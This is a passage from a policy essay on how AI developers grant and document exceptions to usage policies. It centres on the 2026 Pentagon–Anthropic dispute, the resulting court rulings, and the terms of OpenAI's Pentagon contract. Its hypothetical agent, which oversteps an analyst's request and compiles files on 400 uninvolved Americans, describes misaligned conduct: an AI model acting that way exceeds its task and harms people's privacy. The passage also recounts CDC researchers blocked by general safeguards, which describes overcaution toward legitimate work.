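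In return, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a public list of safety goals. It kept the protections already in place. The four revisions since then have both tightened and loosened its commitments. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. But it also promised to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version.

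In July, Anthropic also narrowed its definition of a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress. Under the change, the second condition is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research while overall progress stays constant. Anthropic's promises to delay a model and the only automatic requirement for outside review apply to highly capable models, so the narrower definition makes both less likely to take effect.

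Anthropic released version 3.0 on the same day that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to accept "all lawful uses". The release announcement does not mention the Pentagon. That week, Anthropic loosened a promise about its own development but refused to loosen two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of its models.

### Exceptions for governments

A developer can grant an exception without changing its published rule. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy that covered the Pentagon's access to Claude in January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. Anthropic's stricter rules on cyberattacks had taken effect for ordinary customers four months earlier. A military unit could therefore have permission to use Claude to break into a foreign network, although a company that used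 it to break into a competitor's network would violate the rules for ordinary customers.

There are decent reasons to treat an army differently from a company, since an army has legal powers that a company lacks and answers, at least in principle, to courts and a legislature. But Anthropic could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model, so it gave its broadest permissions to the customer whose use it could check least. The two restrictions that became Anthropic's red lines were in the Pentagon's policy throughout.

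The CDC encountered refusals because of a different mismatch. The public health agency was using Anthropic's general commercial model instead of Claude Gov. A question about how a pathogen spreads can come from an epidemiologist or from someone planning an attack, and safeguards built for the general public have to account for both. The government later raised the episode repeatedly in Anthropic's lawsuit, but the court found nothing to suggest that the CDC considered the limits malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with the solution.

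An email in the court record describes the matter as "almost resolved". Anthropic said it had worked with partners and the government to make the model usable "in a manner appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise". That description doesn't identify which safeguards changed, who approved the change or whether it would expire. The CDC probably had a very good case for an exception, but Anthropic could use the same wording to describe an exception for a customer with a poor one.

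### One model, two sets of safeguards

Developers have begun to turn such arrangements into standard products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, says they are the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

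Anthropic had described the idea two years earlier, in October 2024, when it planned a tiered system that would judge applicants on their overall trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use. Vetting would compensate for weaker safeguards. OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for security work. Its *Changelog* (2026) records two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which opened to approved defenders in August for explicitly authorised work. Blue is the starting point for most defensive tasks. OpenAI has also given Australia, Canada, Japan, several European countries and others trusted access for cyber defence, and it offers selected government partners a biology model called GPT-Rosalind.

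Tiers also help ordinary customers. In the invented example of a developer with a million sessions a day, a good detector raised 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. If 6,000 of the false alarms came from security firms and laboratories, moving those customers to a separate tier would leave 3,999 false alarms. Still only 2.3% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but reviewers would have about 60% fewer to read, and the developer wouldn't need to loosen the detector for everyone in response to penetration testers' complaints.

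One drawback is that each approved account becomes worth stealing. A developer that vets an organisation also learns little about the particular employee or agent using its account. And a tier has to exclude some applicants. If the developer approves nearly every paying business that applies, it has loosened the general rule without changing its wording.

### What an exception should record

A developer that grants an exception should be able to show later what it allowed and why. The table compares an invented record for a health agency with the fairly detailed terms that OpenAI sets out, including those in its national security principles.

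| Item | Invented record | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | An outbreak team with 40 named users | Applies only to the approved partner |
| Use | Questions on how a pathogen spreads and resists drugs; no help in making or altering one | Applies only to the approved use |
| Approver | A named safety official outside the sales department | OpenAI, with no role named |
| End date | 12 months, or the release of a more capable model | None specified |
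| Monitoring | The agency keeps logs, and the developer reads a monthly sample | Safeguards are a factor in approval; high-risk government uses should allow official oversight, with audit logs or similar tools where needed |
| Disclosure | The developer publishes the number and type of exceptions each year | OpenAI shares precedents with its staff, where law and security allow |

Developers can easily neglect an exception's end date, but it matters a good deal with agents because models can complete much longer tasks each year. A permission written for a model that summarised documents may soon cover an agent that runs an investigation. Old permissions can also outlast a stricter policy. OpenAI confirms that express permissions in existing agreements stayed in force when it tightened its rules in November 2026.

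It matters who approves an exception, because the salesperson who brings in a large contract is badly placed to judge whether the customer deserves special terms. The record should also include the reason for the exception, so that a later reviewer can check whether that reason still holds.

OpenAI compares its process to common law, in which past decisions gradually make the rules clearer. But common law courts normally publish their judgments, and the losing side can appeal. If only OpenAI's employees can read its precedents, then only they, and not the people affected, can object when a decision departs from an earlier one.

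### Telling erosion from correction

A developer erodes a rule when it weakens the rule because keeping it has become expensive, and corrects a rule when it finds that the rule blocks harmless uses or fails to stop harmful ones. Erosion and correction can produce the same edit, and developers tend to call both "clarification". Four questions help to tell them apart, and the answers are nearly opposite for Anthropic's change on political content and Google's change on weapons.

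| Question | Anthropic on political content, 2025 | Google on weapons, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the stated reason concern the rule's effects? | Yes: it limited research, education and writing | Mostly no: it concerns competition and geopolitics |
| Does the new text still forbid the harm behind the old rule? | Largely: deception, disruption and voter targeting | Not specifically: a general weighing of benefits and risks |
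| Did the developer explain the change openly and in advance? | Yes, a month before it took effect | It announced new principles without mentioning weapons |
| Did the old rule stand in the way of a valuable deal? | None is known | Google won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million five months later |

Anthropic's change looks like a correction, although the evidence of users' complaints comes from Anthropic itself, and the company may also have had a commercial motive, since political consultants are customers. Google's change looks like erosion. The timing of its Pentagon agreement is weak evidence by itself, because Anthropic and xAI won similar agreements that month, but the other answers support this reading.

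The tests for erosion show whether pressure led a developer to weaken or drop a promise, which matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on the next one. They don't settle whether the new policy is wrong. A person who thinks democracies need the best available weapons may be glad that Google changed its mind.

Other changes are harder to classify as corrections or erosion. OpenAI's old ban on military use also prohibited harmless paperwork, and its replacement still prohibited weapons, which suggests a correction. But the company didn't mention the military in its changelog, and it wanted the work that the ban prevented. Anthropic's decision to drop the pause is harder still. The company explained its reasons at length and reported a real defect in the old rule. But it acted when a threshold was getting close, and the new text no longer guarantees what the old one appeared to guarantee.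 On balance, this was probably erosion, though Anthropic disclosed it unusually well.

Small changes deserve the same questions. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months because, the company said, rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, it narrowed a security standard to no longer require protecting its models against sophisticated insiders, and it activated that standard for the first time the same month. It called the change minor and argued that the misuse it feared was more likely to come from users who got round the safeguards than from theft by an employee. That may well be right, but a developer that changes a requirement just before having to meet it should expect people to suspect its motives.

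An outsider cannot use the four questions to tell whether exceptions have weakened a policy, because exceptions leave its text unchanged. The outsider would also need to know how much use takes place under special terms. If three exempt customers account for 40% of a developer's traffic, the published policy applies to only the other 60%.

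## What happened when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses"?

By the autumn of 2025, Anthropic had already lifted several of its ordinary restrictions for the Pentagon, which then asked it to lift the rest. The lawsuits that followed made public the kind of emails and memoranda that a developer and its customer normally keep private. Judge Rita Lin's August 2026 ruling in the US District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account and relies largely on undisputed facts.

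### From a security clearance to an ultimatum

The Pentagon had not previously treated Anthropic's two red lines as a security problem. While both were in force, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, approved Claude for their most sensitive unclassified work. The planned two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, followed a month later. In its complaint, Anthropic says the Pentagon had agreed to both limits. Even if it had not, it had used Claude for about two years through contractors who had accepted them.

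The dispute began with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted an "all lawful uses" clause that would also cover its contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its red lines on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From 4 December, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael argued about those two red lines by email and exchanged draft contract language.

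On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. His memorandum included a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The order made a compromise harder, because any deal that kept Anthropic's red lines would now need an exception to Hegseth's own policy. Amodei was also committing himself in public. He published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democratic governments, and discussed the subject in a *New York Times* interview in February. Schelling had warned that two negotiators who both bind themselves may be unable to agree, and by mid-February Hegseth and Amodei were close to that position.

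Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not say that its models were unsafe or insecure. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it.

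Amodei refused on 26 February, saying in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The designations and the "very close" email

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this meant that those companies could not use Claude even for work unrelated to the military. GSA and several other agencies began cutting off access the same day.

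The formal justification came afterwards. Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, finished a four-page memorandum on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday, and Anthropic received a letter on Wednesday. On Thursday, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

On Wednesday morning, Michael had also emailed Amodei about Anthropic's latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, apparently attaching new language of his own. Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in his memorandum.

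The email is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, since the two sides might have been close because the Pentagon was about to accept the red lines, or because Anthropic was about to accept a definition that left little of them.

They never signed. On the day of the email, The Information published an internal message in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of "straight up lies" about the agreement OpenAI had just announced. Anthropic published his apology for the message the next day. The message can't have helped, although Hegseth had already signed the determination by then.

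### Anthropic's argument: unreliable models and outdated law

Anthropic objected that Claude could not yet operate autonomous weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei told Michael in January that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. His argument deserved to be taken seriously, because a developer knows things about its model that a customer doesn't.

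The Pentagon's own case supported the argument against letting Claude choose targets without supervision. If the model is too unpredictable to be trusted in a military network, it is surely too unpredictable for that task. Michael's memorandum described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and government lawyers later told the court that the technology was inherently opaque. When the appeals court heard the case in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

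But the Pentagon already tests each new Claude model, and it could have relied on its own tests of Claude in autonomous weapons. Unreliability is a good reason for a developer to warn a customer or withhold a product for now, but a weaker reason for the developer, rather than the customer, to decide when the model is good enough.

One of Amodei's two points about surveillance was that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Suppose an analyst asks an agent to map a foreign smuggler's contacts. The agent finds that some of them are Americans, looks up those Americans' families and employers to be thorough, and returns files on 400 people the analyst never asked about. This agent fails in the same way as the recruiter's agent that compiles a health profile, and better models or narrower permissions might fix the problem.

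Amodei's other point, that existing law does not address what AI makes possible, applies even if a model does exactly what the analyst asks. If legislators, not companies, should update the law, that is a good reason for Anthropic to lobby Congress, but it doesn't oblige the company to supply the tool in the meantime.

The Pentagon is not known to have planned anything that either red line would have blocked. Lin's ruling describes no plan to use Claude for mass surveillance or in weapons without human oversight. The dispute was mainly about who would decide whether to allow these uses if the Pentagon wanted them later.

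### The Pentagon's argument: no veto for a supplier

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Unlike Amodei, the President and his appointees answer to voters and Congress for how they fight. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a more practical version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He says a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful uses of AI that the military depends on.

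Doubt about what a contract allows can delay or prevent lawful work, even if the supplier never interferes. Suppose investigators looking for a bomber have a valid legal order to search the messages of 50,000 Americans and want Claude to do it tonight. Whether this counts as "mass surveillance" depends on how the contract is read. Lawyers could argue about it for a week, and a cautious officer might not use Claude at all. An "all lawful uses" clause wouldn't eliminate such doubts, because the law can be unclear too, but the government's own lawyers would resolve them.

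The Pentagon's most serious allegation was that Anthropic wanted to make some of these decisions itself. In his memorandum, Michael wrote that the company had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained this claim in a declaration to the court on 24 March. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company "in real time" to ask for an exception to one of its red lines.

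If that is accurate, "veto" is a fair word. No commander would want to wait for a software company to answer the phone during an attack. But it would also mean that Anthropic was willing to waive the restriction for this customer in some circumstances, so it would not strictly have been a red line.

Anthropic says it has never believed that a private company should be involved in operational decisions, and that its two limits concern broad areas of use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. The court described the alleged phone call as an offer to permit an exception. But Lin decided the case without a trial, so nobody cross-examined the people at the meeting. Someone at Anthropic may well have offered some flexibility for emergencies, which Michael took as a demand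 for control.

The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic might sabotage Claude. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from updated models. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They had little choice but to concede this, because Anthropic could not see or control a deployed model.

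The remaining possibility was that Anthropic would secretly alter a future version of Claude. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so it needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular. It pointed to the company's public statements and to the executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though one question is weak evidence that a company would sabotage its own product. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that media reports in the court record identified the operation as the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

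On the whole, the record supports the Pentagon's complaint that a vague restriction creates uncertainty for commanders, but it gives very little support to the claims that Anthropic sought command authority or planned sabotage. The Pentagon was also free to buy from another company at any point if it disliked a restriction.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier. Congress wrote the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military systems through a globalised technology industry. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulatory law, describes the 2018 law as rarely used.

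Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains that a company can contest a § 3252 designation in an ordinary federal trial court, but must contest one under the 2018 law in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. The wording of the 2018 law in the table comes from Bot Mutiny and from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

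| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | A similar list that adds "extract data" and ends with "otherwise manipulate" |
| Final decision so far | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The courts also disagreed about whether to block the government's actions while the cases were pending. Lin blocked the President's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon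 obtains AI during a war. Contractors therefore still could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts, as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported. They could use it for their other business.

### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin held on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Much of her evidence came from the officials' own words. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk.

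The government replied that it would have treated a supplier the same way if it had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because the record contained no sign that anyone in the Pentagon had seen Anthropic as a supply chain risk until the argument became public. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

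She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting before the company could respond. Michael's memorandum relied on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could disable a deployed model. The company could have corrected him in a letter if he had asked.

Lin read § 3252 as covering covert acts by an adversary, such as hacking. She did not think it covered a company that openly, even stubbornly, insists on a contract term. She reasoned that if distrust alone were enough, the limits Congress put on the Secretary's power would mean nothing.

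The Pentagon had skipped steps too. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees that didn't discuss any. Pentagon regulations also required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, whose job at the time was to get Anthropic to sign.

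The government didn't defend Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. Anthropic had said immediately that he had no authority to impose it, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favour of some agencies that had taken no final action. She did not require anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon can still lawfully end its relationship with Anthropic. So although Anthropic won on almost every claim, the ruling did not restore the business it had before the dispute.

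### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority read two verbs in the statute broadly. To "manipulate" a product, as CCIA quotes the opinion, is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" a function is "to decline to grant or allow" it. Neither meaning requires bad intentions. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions were "noble" but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

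Anthropic pointed out that it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever because it needs systems that are not "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). This is a better argument than the one in Michael's memorandum, because Anthropic does control what it trains into the next model. But Lin had noted that the government offered no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests would miss a hidden change.

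The majority was much more forgiving of the Pentagon's procedure than Lin was. The Pentagon had claimed urgency and given Anthropic no advance notice, but it sent its supporting materials on 19 March, considered the company's response and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision. The majority therefore treated any error as harmless, since an earlier hearing would presumably have ended the same way. It also allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" without examining every use of Claude by every major contractor.

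The two statutory rulings can both be right. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of § 3252, because that law has a narrower definition. The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile, since both courts were interpreting much the same events. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

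Hegseth's ultimatum is good evidence for the majority's view. On 24 February he threatened to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted the term, which suggests that accepting it would have prevented the designation. But government lawyers later told Lin that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its rights under the contract. Lin concluded that signing on 27 February would not have prevented the designation. If so, Anthropic's refusal to sign can't fully explain it.

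Most plausibly, the refusal set off the punishment and anger at Anthropic's public statements made it harsher. The exclusion the D.C. Circuit reviewed covered Pentagon work and could have resulted from a contract dispute. The measures before Lin included a boycott that no statute allowed and an order to agencies that have nothing to do with war, such as the housing finance regulator. Both are difficult to explain as responses to a contract term.

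### When an open restriction becomes a risk

Henderson thought Anthropic did not meet even the 2018 definition. She read "manipulate" as another kind of deliberate, deceptive subversion because the statute lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She thought Congress did not mean to cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she thought Anthropic did meet the definition, but that would be an odd reason to dissent and contradicts the passages that Bot Mutiny and CCIA quote.

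She then described how the majority's definitions would affect other suppliers. Suppose a developer sells the Pentagon a model under a contract that forbids mass surveillance, and trains the model to refuse such work. The training controls how the product operates, and the restriction declines to allow a function. Under the majority's reading, the developer has therefore manipulated the product in order to deny a function, even though the Pentagon signed the contract containing the restriction. CCIA quotes her as saying that a supplier willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty".

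Lin treated Anthropic's openness about its restrictions as a reason to doubt that it would turn to sabotage. Under the majority's definitions, that openness proves the Pentagon's case, because Anthropic announced in advance what it would refuse to allow.

According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to give the Secretary what he wanted or risk the same label. A developer that wants Pentagon business would therefore have a reason to drop its restrictions before anyone objects. Or it might keep them in the contract but make sure it can't enforce them, which would satisfy customers and employees who read the contract without protecting anyone.

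Under the ruling, a restriction is a supply chain risk only if the Pentagon decides that it endangers national security, and a court can check whether the Pentagon had grounds. The Pentagon may also tolerate a limit that it finds harmless or that a supplier it likes has asked for. But the majority was very deferential on national security, and a supplier deciding whether to insist on a restriction can't know how a future Secretary will see it. The 2018 law concerns only government procurement, so a private bank that dislikes a developer's terms has no comparable power.

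On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. The designation remains in effect because the court never suspended it. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny cites a *WIRED* report that the two rulings could be under appeal for years.

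### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Some customers reacted within weeks. A partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that regulates medicines. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company, and some investors raised similar concerns. Defence contractors began assessing how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it.

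Anthropic's estimate of its losses was far larger. It told the court that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high because it was seeking an injunction, but the government did not rebut the estimate with evidence of its own.

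Even a much lower figure would exceed the value of the original agreement, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the government's measures threatened to cost Anthropic at least 20 times as much in 2026 as losing that agreement. Anthropic knew most of this when it refused on 26 February, because Hegseth had threatened two days earlier to cut it off from other agencies and from companies that work with the Pentagon. Its refusal is therefore fairly strong evidence that it cared about the two red lines, whatever was in the draft contracts of early March.

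Anthropic avoided the worst harm. The government pointed to news reports from April and June about the company's growing revenue, and to its rising valuation. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked most of the measures in March, before they could do their full damage. However, the D.C. Circuit left the designation it was reviewing in force throughout that period. The growth therefore suggests that Anthropic could survive being shut out of Pentagon contracts, but it doesn't show that the company could have survived the wider boycott.

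Some customers may have preferred a developer that had refused the Pentagon, but Anthropic also announced Mythos, a powerful new model, on 7 April, and demand for better models could explain the growth just as well. The growth therefore doesn't show that keeping the red lines brought in as much revenue as it lost.

Mythos also led parts of the government to work with Anthropic again. Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model before releasing it outside the company. Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on it on 17 April, and news outlets reported around the same time that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, so an agency under Hegseth's authority was reportedly adopting a model from a company he had designated a security risk six weeks earlier. Officials' strong demand for Mythos probably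 protected Anthropic at least as much as its lawyers did, and a developer with a more ordinary model could not count on that protection.

Since the September ruling, contractors have had a new reason to drop Anthropic. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation doesn't require this, but a contractor with both military and civilian clients would have to keep Claude out of every Pentagon project and be able to prove it. Using another developer's model for everything may be cheaper.

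## Did the contracts other companies signed keep the same red lines?

OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The company said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had added a third. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists the three banned uses as mass surveillance inside the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit". The contract clauses quoted in the post are much weaker than this list, because they mostly hold the Pentagon to laws and policies that already applied to it.

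The table takes the main phrases in order. The last row comes from an amendment that OpenAI announced on 2 March.

| Contract wording | What it forbids | What it leaves to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| "all lawful purposes" | Illegal uses | Any lawful use that no other clause excludes |
| "independently direct" autonomous weapons | A model that controls a weapon alone | A model that picks targets for an operator to confirm |
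| "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Breaking an existing rule on human control | Much of the decision about when to require human control |
| Decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" | Skipping an approval that some rule demands | Decisions that no such rule covers |
| "unconstrained monitoring" | Monitoring Americans' private information without limits | Monitoring it within limits |
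| "intentionally" and "deliberate" | Setting out to watch Americans, including with purchased data | Data on Americans that an agent gathers along the way |

### Weapons and automated decisions

OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control, and there may be few such rules. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US senator Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does have a policy, Directive 3000.09, that requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren asked how the Pentagon decides what level is appropriate. If it decides that an officer need only approve a type of target in advance, OpenAI's clause probably allows that too.

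The contract also requires AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems" to pass rigorous testing. This suggests that it allows the model in some autonomous systems, though not necessarily in weapons.

The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same gap. Suppose an agent scores 10,000 employees for reliability and suspends the security clearances of the lowest 200 overnight. The contract forbids this only if a regulation requires an official to approve each suspension, even though most people would call it a high-stakes automated decision.

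### Surveillance, before and after the amendment

The original surveillance clause required the Pentagon to obey the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and several intelligence laws. It also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, as saying that such wording is "not a complete prohibition" and leaves the company's leaders room to manoeuvre. A programme covering the whole country would still be constrained if it deleted its files after five years. It is also unclear whether "private information" includes location records that anyone can buy. Warren says the Pentagon regularly acquires commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data.

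Glover reports that customers quickly began uninstalling ChatGPT at a rate nearly 300% higher than before, and that chief executive Sam Altman admitted the announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the Pentagon then agreed to add two sentences to the contract, but had not formally signed them when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported them. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon understands this ban to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data it has bought.

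The amendment made the contract considerably stronger. It omits the word "mass", so deliberately tracking even one American would violate it. It also appears to forbid buying Americans' data and using it to track them, which the law often allows. The Pentagon seems to have accepted a limit on lawful use from OpenAI within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on one. A government lawyer could argue that the amendment's first sentence forbids only illegal surveillance because it begins "Consistent with applicable laws", but the explicit mention of purchased data makes that reading hard to defend.

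The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" matter more with agents than with a chatbot. If an agent mapping a foreign smuggler's contacts returns files on 400 Americans nobody asked about, no one intended to watch those Americans. The published sentences don't cover whether the analyst must delete the files. Searching them later for a particular American would presumably be deliberate, but keeping them might not be.

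OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. This limit is much clearer because it depends on who the user is, not on anyone's intentions. However, OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" it, and it does not appear in the contract language the company quoted.

### OpenAI's other protections

OpenAI argues that critics pay too much attention to the contract wording. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway", and that US law already constrains the worst outcomes. She has a point, since a clause can't block a request, but the technical controls then have to enforce any limits the contract leaves out.

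One of these controls is that OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is true of a drone that has to choose a target after losing its radio link, but a cloud model could still choose a building and send its coordinates to a missile with no AI on board. Glover recounts that a source told The Verge that cloud software already does much of the work leading up to a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets. Cloud-only supply therefore rules out certain weapons but leaves it to the contract to restrict how models choose targets. It doesn't limit surveillance, because analysing that much data normally happens in the cloud.

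OpenAI also runs its own classifiers, which it says let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". This gives it an advantage over Anthropic, which could not see the Pentagon's prompts on classified networks. If an analyst asks the model to rank 60 buildings for a strike, a classifier can probably detect that the request involves targeting. But the weapons clause depends on whether an officer will examine each building and whether Pentagon policy requires that, and a classifier can't determine either.

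Blocking the request might itself cause a dispute. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that both sides cared so much about the "all lawful use" wording because they believed it would prevent a developer from building safeguards that refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. Mulligan, however, says the Pentagon told OpenAI to "refuse whatever requests you want" as long as it didn't try to govern operations through a usage policy. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards. If the contract contains those words, they settle the question in OpenAI's favour, but the company did not quote that part.

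The cleared staff are harder to assess. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract files that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees set up and use the system, including at combatant commands, which run military operations. These engineers could notice misuse, but their job under that clause is to make the product work for the customer, and reporting the customer would be awkward for them. The amendment's "System Oversight" section might give someone a clearer duty to check, but the government blacked out all of it.

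OpenAI also says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by changing its policy. The quoted text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but the sentence about human control refers to whatever "Department policy requires", without a date. A reader would normally take that to mean the policy in force when someone uses the system. Another clause may freeze the rules, but outsiders can't check because, as The Intercept (2026) reported in March, neither side would release the contract.

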